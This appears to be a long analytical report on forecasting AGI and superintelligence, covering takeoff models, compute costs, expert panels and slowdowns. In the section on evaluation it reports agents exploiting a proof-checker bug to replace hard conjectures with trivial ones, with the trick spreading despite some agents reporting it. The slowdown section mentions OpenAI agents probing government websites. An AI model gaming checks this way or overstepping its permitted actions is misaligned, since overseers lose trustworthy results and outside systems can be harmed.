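| More computing power, larger models and more data | effective compute grows about tenfold a year | how much ability each increase adds |
| New methods | none | when they arrive and what they add |
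| Recursive improvement | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | whether acceleration continues without people |
| Large groups of AI systems | the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year | whether groups solve what single systems can't |

The first route has the longest track record, but more computing power helps only if there is a good way to use it. Chess programs get stronger when they can search more positions, but none could search every possible game, and they became superhuman by learning which positions to ignore. Today's language models also improve when they can think for longer, but Genewein and colleagues note that this improvement levels off fairly soon. Scaling up therefore probably has to be combined with better methods, and we have no trend from which to predict them.

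In the third route, AI writes better code for its successor and produces proofs, tools and worked solutions that become training data for the next model. AlphaGo Zero improved in the second way. It searched for better moves than the ones it first proposed, then trained itself to propose those moves immediately. Genewein and colleagues add a third form, in which specialisation makes a group of AI systems more efficient and the group uses the freed resources to grow and specialise further. They doubt that this matters much yet, since most groups today are copies of one general model with different instructions.

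### From cheap workers to superintelligence

The argument from numbers starts with the cost of running AI that already exists. At the fourfold yearly saving that Genewein and colleagues expect from better chips and software, a workload that costs $1 billion today would after six years cost

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^{6}} \approx \$244{,}000$$

and after eight years about $15,000. The prices that customers pay for a fixed benchmark score have fallen even faster since 2023, by 5- to 13-fold a year in the studies they cite. Those prices also reflect competition between sellers, so they are a less reliable guide to costs.

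Suppose the first AGI costs $100,000 a year to run and does the work of one expert. An organisation of 20,000 experts does 200,000 years of work in a decade. Doing that work in one year would take 200,000 copies of the AGI and cost $20 billion. Six years later, it would cost about $5 million, which thousands of companies could afford. On this calculation, the labour in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence becomes cheap soon after AGI arrives, even if AI gets no smarter.

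The amount of labour is only part of the definition. Some steps in a project have to wait for others. If such steps make up a tenth of a ten-year project, the project takes at least a year no matter how many workers join. Digital workers can partly avoid this limit because faster chips let each of them think faster, which no organisation can do for its human staff.

A harder objection is that adding copies may not solve a problem that no single copy can solve. If each copy has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 10,000 copies and 99% with 50,000. If each copy's chance is zero, adding more doesn't help. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't fully independent. Someone or something also has to identify the one correct answer among 10,000. A computer can do this for proofs written in Lean,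 but a company can't try out 10,000 business strategies.

Human organisations show that a group can nevertheless do what no member can. No single person could design and build a modern computer chip. People achieve this by learning different things and dividing up the work, and AI groups would have several advantages in doing the same:

- A company can copy a trained specialist, including everything it has learned, as often as it needs to.
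- Copies can share their experience directly, where people have to condense it into words.
- They can read several books in seconds and keep far more in working memory than a person can.
- They can move to better hardware, and pause or restart without losing anything.
- One AI in charge could talk to every worker at once, so the group would need fewer layers of management.

Genewein and colleagues list all but the last of these as advantages that grow with computing power. They also mention a possible drawback. Slow communication may have forced people to form compact, abstract ideas, and machines that can exchange huge amounts of data may have less need to. Researchers have begun to study how the performance of such groups changes with their size, but so far most of the benefit comes from working in parallel. How much a group of near-identical models gains beyond that is still unknown.

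Cheap copies are therefore a plausible route to superhuman performance on work that can be divided up and checked, such as searching software for vulnerabilities. For other work, the copies would have to use their collective results to train better individual AIs. For this reason, Ord calls rapid growth in efficiency a labour explosion instead of an intelligence explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

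### What could slow the transition

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles. Four of them could also delay AGI: a shortage of training data, the cost of chips and energy, the limits of today's neural networks, and the increasing difficulty of research. They think the last is probably minor once AI can do research. Keeping chips improving at a steady rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the cost of running AI falls to a quarter each year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers on the same budget after about two years. This comparison leaves out the equipment the additional researchers would need for their experiments.

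A fifth obstacle, the "abstraction barrier", is that AI trained mainly on human writing may be very good at combining human concepts but unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to relativity. If they are right, AI would have to develop new concepts from observations and experiments, which would tie its progress to the pace of laboratory work. The evidence for this barrier is mostly the thought experiment itself. AI's recent work in mathematics counts somewhat against it, though a new proof usually requires less conceptual change than a new theory of physics.

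Evaluation is a more immediate problem. Developers improve a model by measuring which version is better, and people can't reliably grade work they don't understand. Automatic checks can fail too. In one experiment, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they couldn't stop it. Such faults matter more above the human level, because experts would find it harder to notice when an AI exploits a fault.

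The last obstacle is a deliberate slowdown, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash. Military and economic competition between countries discourages such a slowdown. Forecasters can't predict what governments will do from trends in computing power or test scores, so they have to state their assumptions about government action in any technical forecast.

### How far and how fast automated research could go

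Estimates of the time from automated research to superintelligence come almost entirely from modeling. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modeled what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

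At the current rate of 14 ECI points a year, three years of progress is 42 points, almost exactly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Their more likely outcome is therefore another gain of that size within a year. That would be an enormous change, but nobody can tell whether it would be enough for superintelligence.

The size of the explosion depends on how much room for improvement is left. The paper bases its estimate of this on various people's guesses about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, which others then reviewed. One author has since conceded in an online discussion that this number is far more uncertain than the paper's simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. It should also make small ones more likely if the range widens in both directions. Ord lists several limits that might stop progress, including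 those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. These could all be well below the limits of intelligence itself.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* used a simpler method to estimate speed. It estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then adjusted for how much AI would speed them up. Suppose people would need 20 years to get from AI that matches the best researchers to superintelligence. The step would take about five months if AI made progress 50 times as fast, four years at 5 times, and ten years at the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. A takeoff of a few months therefore requires a speed-up many times larger than any that researchers have measured.

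The AI Futures Project's later model simulates the whole sequence many times with different assumptions. In December 2025, with Eli Lifland's settings, 26% of the runs went from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. Some runs reached superintelligence a few months after full research automation, while in others the acceleration faded until more computing power became available. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo wrote in the December update that he trusted the model's takeoff speeds less than its dates for the automated coder.

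In August 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected an assumption that had made takeoff too fast in its model of AI progress. The earlier version left out the time needed to train a new AI model, a delay Ord also stresses, so AI benefited from a software improvement as soon as someone discovered it. In the corrected version, which simulates the training runs, takeoff is somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs are less likely.

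Brendan Halstead then adjusted the model's results by hand to account for what it leaves out. He capped the time from the automated coder to AGI at two years in a quarter of the runs, five years in another quarter and ten years in a third, and set no cap in the rest. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of all runs, in case real research has delays that the model omits. The caps guarantee at least a 50% chance that AGI follows the automated coder within five years, whatever the model calculates. This is a reasonable way to express his judgement, but the 50% is not evidence from the simulation.

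The Project's intervals to superintelligence also use its own definition. Meeting the stricter one by Genewein and colleagues could take longer.

### How much more intelligence could achieve

Even a very intelligent system might not achieve much more than people do if something other than intelligence limits the results, and experiments are the clearest example. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including seven years of trials in patients. An AI that did all the other work instantly would still need those seven years, so development would be only 1.4 times as fast.

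Some things are also very hard to predict, however clever the forecaster. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only 20 days. Economies and societies are hard to predict for similar reasons, and also because people react to the predictions. Institutions cause delays too, since a better design for a power station doesn't shorten the planning inquiry.

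The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on such limits. They expect AI to change the world about as profoundly as earlier general technologies did, over decades and slowly enough for societies to adapt. In their view, few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations are so great that a machine can far outperform people. For example, they predict that AI will not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained teams of people.

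The usual reply is that a theoretical limit may be far above what people achieve. No computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, but good approximations were enough to beat every human. Genewein and colleagues add that, for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can get may be to find the best one and run it, so neither side can settle the question by citing a theoretical limit.

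Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments needed for each success. If one in ten drugs now passes its trials and better judgement raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, although each would still take seven years. This gain is also limited, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

The returns to intelligence therefore probably differ widely between fields. They should be high in mathematics and software, where AI can test its ideas on a computer, and lower where results depend on patients, voters or the weather. AI research is closer to the first group, so slow progress in medicine would not necessarily delay more capable AI, but it would limit what that AI could accomplish in its first years. It could also keep AI from meeting a strict definition of superintelligence, since no system can greatly outperform human experts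 at a task where they are already close to the limit.

There is strong evidence that AI can far surpass the best humans in narrow fields with reliable scoring. The evidence partly supports the forecast that, within a few years of AGI, large groups of AI systems would outperform human organisations on work that can be divided and checked. Costs have fallen steadily, but nobody has shown how the ability of such groups grows with their size. There is only weak evidence that general superintelligence would arrive within any particular number of years after AGI. No data series measures general ability above the human level, and estimates of the interval depend on speed-ups and limits that nobody has observed.

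## Combining the steps into one forecast

A forecast of superintelligence combines judgements about every step on the way there, and the evidence for several of those steps is weak. The obvious method is to estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. As a purely illustrative example, five steps with an 80% chance each give

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

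so a forecaster who thinks every step is likely would think the whole chain unlikely. The rule is correct, but the 80% has to be a true conditional probability, and people rarely estimate those.

### Why multiplying can mislead

AGI can by definition do virtually all cognitive work, including AI research. In a chain where AGI comes first, the probability that AI will eventually do AI research without people should therefore be close to 100%, even if someone might put it at 80% today. In a chain of five steps at 80% each, correcting that step alone raises the result from 33% to 41%. Without such corrections, the result depends mostly on how many steps the forecaster divides the path into, since ten steps at 80% would give only 11%.

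The steps also share causes. Suppose there is a 75% chance that today's methods keep working. If they do, each of the five steps has a 95% chance, and if they don't, each has a 35% chance. Taken separately, every step still has an 80% chance (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35). But the chance of all five is now

$$0.75 \times 0.95^5 + 0.25 \times 0.35^5 \approx 0.58$$

because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Success at the early steps is evidence that the methods work, which should make a forecaster more confident about the later ones.

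A single chain also leaves out other routes. The AI Futures Project expects automated AI research before AGI, so a calculation that requires AGI first would count that order as a failure. If the five-step chain has a 33% chance of success and an independent route has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%.

A vivid, detailed scenario can seem more probable than its parts allow. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the team had to choose particular goals for the AI in its scenario, although it gave that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A scenario that includes only the most likely event each month can also leave out events that are likely over a longer period. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, such a scenario would never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is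 67%.

The median waits for successive steps can't always be added to get the median for the whole sequence. Suppose three steps each have a median wait of two years. If the waits are independent and each step has the same chance of happening every month until it does, the median for all three together is about 7.7 years, because long delays add more time than short ones save. If the delays always rose and fell together, the median would be six years. A scenario's date may also not be a median. According to Lifland, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing AI 2027. By publication his median was later, but the team still saw 2027 as close to the single most likely year, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

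### Small differences in growth rate

Uncertainty about a growth rate does little damage over a year and a great deal over ten. If a quantity grows exponentially at an uncertain rate, the uncertainty in its logarithm after $t$ years is

$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + t^2 \sigma_g^2}$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the uncertainty in today's value and $\sigma_g$ the uncertainty in the yearly growth rate. If today's value could be off by a factor of two and each year's growth by another factor of two, the projection is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 after one year and 34 after five. By then, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate, and measuring today's value perfectly would hardly help.

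The spread in dates also grows as the threshold gets further away. The table shows how long it takes to reach a threshold at three doubling times, each of which fits some part of METR's data.

| Doublings needed | 3 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each | Fastest to slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months | 16 months | 28 months | 16 months |
| 8 | 24 months | 32 months | 56 months | 32 months |
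| 16 | 48 months | 64 months | 112 months | 64 months |

These calculations assume a constant growth rate, and the range is much wider if the rate can change. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model because changing one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has 8 parameters instead of 33, which makes it easier to understand and less likely to fit noise, though it may leave out something important.

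New data can increase the uncertainty. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that if the automated coder looks further away, the probability of its arrival spreads over more years, partly because the group expects growth in compute and the human workforce to slow.

No formula corrects for mistakes in the model itself, so forecasters have to guess how much to adjust its results, if at all. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. Lifland also adjusted the result of the AI 2027 model, whose median for the superhuman coder was December 2028. His own forecast was 2030, and he told readers in August that this now looks closer to the truth.

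### How earlier extrapolations have done

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much training compute AGI would need by comparing it with biological benchmarks, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up or the computation performed by all of evolution. She then projected when developers could afford that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says her premises were impressively correct, including her expectation that compute would keep growing at about its past rate. It also says her conclusion, a date around 2050, was about twenty years too late. Since AGI has not arrived, that criticism is based on a comparison with other forecasts.

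Her estimate of algorithmic progress does look too low. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, while the usual later estimate is a threefold gain in efficiency every year. Over a decade, these rates compound to gains of about 16-fold and 59,000-fold. Correcting this number might not have fixed the forecast, though, because a forecaster who gets an absurd-sounding date can always adjust some other uncertain number until the date sounds reasonable.

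*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critique of Cotra's report, describes other work by the same writer in which different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. An error that large in Cotra's compute requirement would move the forecast date by three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or by 13 years if it grows 1.7-fold a year, the extreme case for a slowdown in compute.

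Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a simpler calculation in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) explains that he counted orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in effective compute. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, and better post-training added further gains. Four years of such growth had led from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he expected a similar leap by 2027 and thought it plausible that AI would then do an AI researcher's work.

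That claim is still open, but others can now be checked. Dubach counts eight technology and infrastructure predictions that had come true by May 2026, such as electricity becoming a binding constraint, and eight predictions about politics and economics that had failed. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) considers revenue his clearest miss, since he forecast an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure in March was $60 billion. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) instead picks his expectation that open models would fade. It finds three major predictions on track, one wrong and four that nobody can grade yet. Claude did most of the analysis for *How did Leopold do?*, and AI wrote part of the scorecard, so neither is a very independent check. They also differ on his worst miss, which shows how much a grade depends on which claims the grader selects.

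AI 2027 made enough numerical predictions to calculate how fast real progress has been relative to the scenario. If a quantity takes twelve months to reach a value that the scenario has it reach in eight, the pace is 67%. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse indicator. By August, the AI Futures Project estimated 70% to 90%.

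In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. This calculation assumes that every step is delayed by the same proportion, which is doubtful when each advance is supposed to speed up the next. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to cause further delay.

The grade also depends on the measure. In August, the speed-up of AI research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead. Most of that reversal must come from better measurement, because the true speed-up can hardly have changed so much in three months. Naam, however, finds that AI's performance on real research tasks is far behind the same scenario. The scenario's non-technical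 predictions did worse. China has not merged its AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and Lifland and colleagues call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest numerical error.

### What the expert panels missed

Expert panels usually rely on judgement more than on explicit extrapolation, and they have underestimated benchmark progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

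The institute's newer panel had similar trouble forecasting results on METR's tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

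Mathematics may provide an even larger surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean. If the proof holds up, it came about one year into the fifteen-year forecast period. The median expert thought such a result more likely than not by 2040, but few of the experts can have expected it so soon.

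A trend line did better at predicting when AI would overtake the best human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected this in 2026 or 2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in spring 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The trend line has therefore been about right so far, although four of the professionals still beat every individual AI.

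These cases suggest that extending straight lines on logarithmic charts has predicted inputs and test scores better than consequences. Revenue forecasts fall somewhere in between. The leading companies' combined revenue reached about $100 billion a year by October, so Aschenbrenner's forecast was only a few months early if it is read as covering all of them. Forecasts of elections, public opinion and Chinese policy had no such trend to extrapolate. However, the sample is small and includes only claims that could be checked within a few years. None of them tests the step from automated research to superintelligence.

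### Where present forecasts part ways

The forecasts in the next table use different milestones, so their dates are not direct competitors.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Jack Clark, 2026 | a model fully trains its successor | more than 60% by end of 2028 |
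| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | around 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI authors | machines better at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026 | AGI, if a majority of the panel recognises it before 2100 | median 2050 |

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance rises from 50% by 2050 to 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. Superforecasters give the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047.

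Part of the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's comes from the step to all cognitive work. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project sets a higher performance standard but no limit on cost. The definitions therefore can't explain a gap of more than twenty years.

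The disagreement starts well before AGI, with the length of tasks AI can complete. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. This time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half doublings. That would happen by about October 2026 if the horizon doubled every four months, and by early 2027 if it doubled every seven. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would require a doubling time of more than two and a half years, several times as long as any METR has measured. Progress by the middle of 2027 can therefore provide some evidence about which side is right about AGI. If the horizon reaches eight hours by then, the panel's later dates will need a different justification, such as a widening gap between performance on tests and in real work.

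According to Murphy and colleagues, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's views have changed slowly. Over nine months, experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 corresponds to electricity. By contrast, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months. Forecasters who extrapolate a recent trend react strongly to each new measurement, even if it is misleading.

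*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes good at coding and then takes over more of AI research, but their predictions diverged after that point. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear way forward, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas or recognising good ones, and often expected the work on ideas to be harder. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

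One company researcher thought reaching 40-hour tasks might take another five doublings. At four months per doubling, that would have happened in spring 2027, but models reportedly reached 40-hour tasks about a year after the interviews. Participants also named researchers becoming unnecessary as a milestone, and that has not happened, so here too the test result came before the practical consequence.

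Company researchers see unreleased models, which gives them better evidence. Participants also pointed out that believers choose to work at these companies, that the companies have investors to impress, and that academic culture rewards scepticism. The sample of 25 can't show who is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the participants came through personal networks or recommendations.

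The forecasts for 2027 have a different weakness, which is that they are not independent confirmations of that date. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and Paul Christiano (an OpenAI board member speaking for himself) all gave more urgent warnings this autumn, but the same partly secret METR report influenced much of that discussion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes how small this circle is (Cotra and Christiano are married) and quotes a sceptic who thinks the report leaves out too much. Cotra agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

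Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates is reasonable but worries that some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and AI still could not do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project calls it likely. He also warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift such dates a lot.

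### What a deliberate slowdown does to the dates

Until August, the AI Futures Project had not decided whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed that they did not. Its forecasts now assume that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible, because it finds that more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does not make that assumption, so its dates should already include the chance of a ban, a war or a pause.

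Turning a technical forecast into a calendar forecast requires estimating how likely a serious slowdown is and how much it would lower the odds. For example, the middle of the 35% to 65% range is a 50% chance of AI as good as top experts before 2028 if nobody slows down. If a serious slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would reduce that 50% to 10%, the calendar forecast is 38% (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1).

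Companies did sometimes slow down in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. By late November, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-month delay would lower the forecast by a little over 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Delays of this length hardly affect a forecast for 2030, but they matter for a claim about a particular month of 2027.

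A company that withholds a model can still use it for research internally, while progress may appear to outsiders to have stalled. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, so a company could build a system with the required abilities well before the definition is met.

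Current proposals would go much further. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security have improved a lot. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity to measure how fast companies are advancing, so that they could agree on a pace. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper report on Kokotajlo, describes his group's "Plan A", which would use global regulation to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That delay would move the date more than most of the technical disagreements in his group's model do.

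A pause may delay AGI by less time than the pause lasts. Suppose all companies stopped training and research for a year while factories kept making chips. Afterwards, the companies would have as much computing power as they would have had without the pause, but their software would be a year behind. If computing power and software each contribute half of progress, the pause would delay AGI by about six months. Limits on chips would remove this advantage, and the AI Futures Project changed its model in August partly to estimate the effect of such limits.

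Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely one event is if another happens, from a causal one, which estimates what difference the other event makes. The distinction matters for slowdowns because companies are most likely to pause when their models have become alarmingly capable. The chance of AGI by 2030 could therefore be higher in worlds where companies pause than in worlds where they don't, even if every pause delays it.
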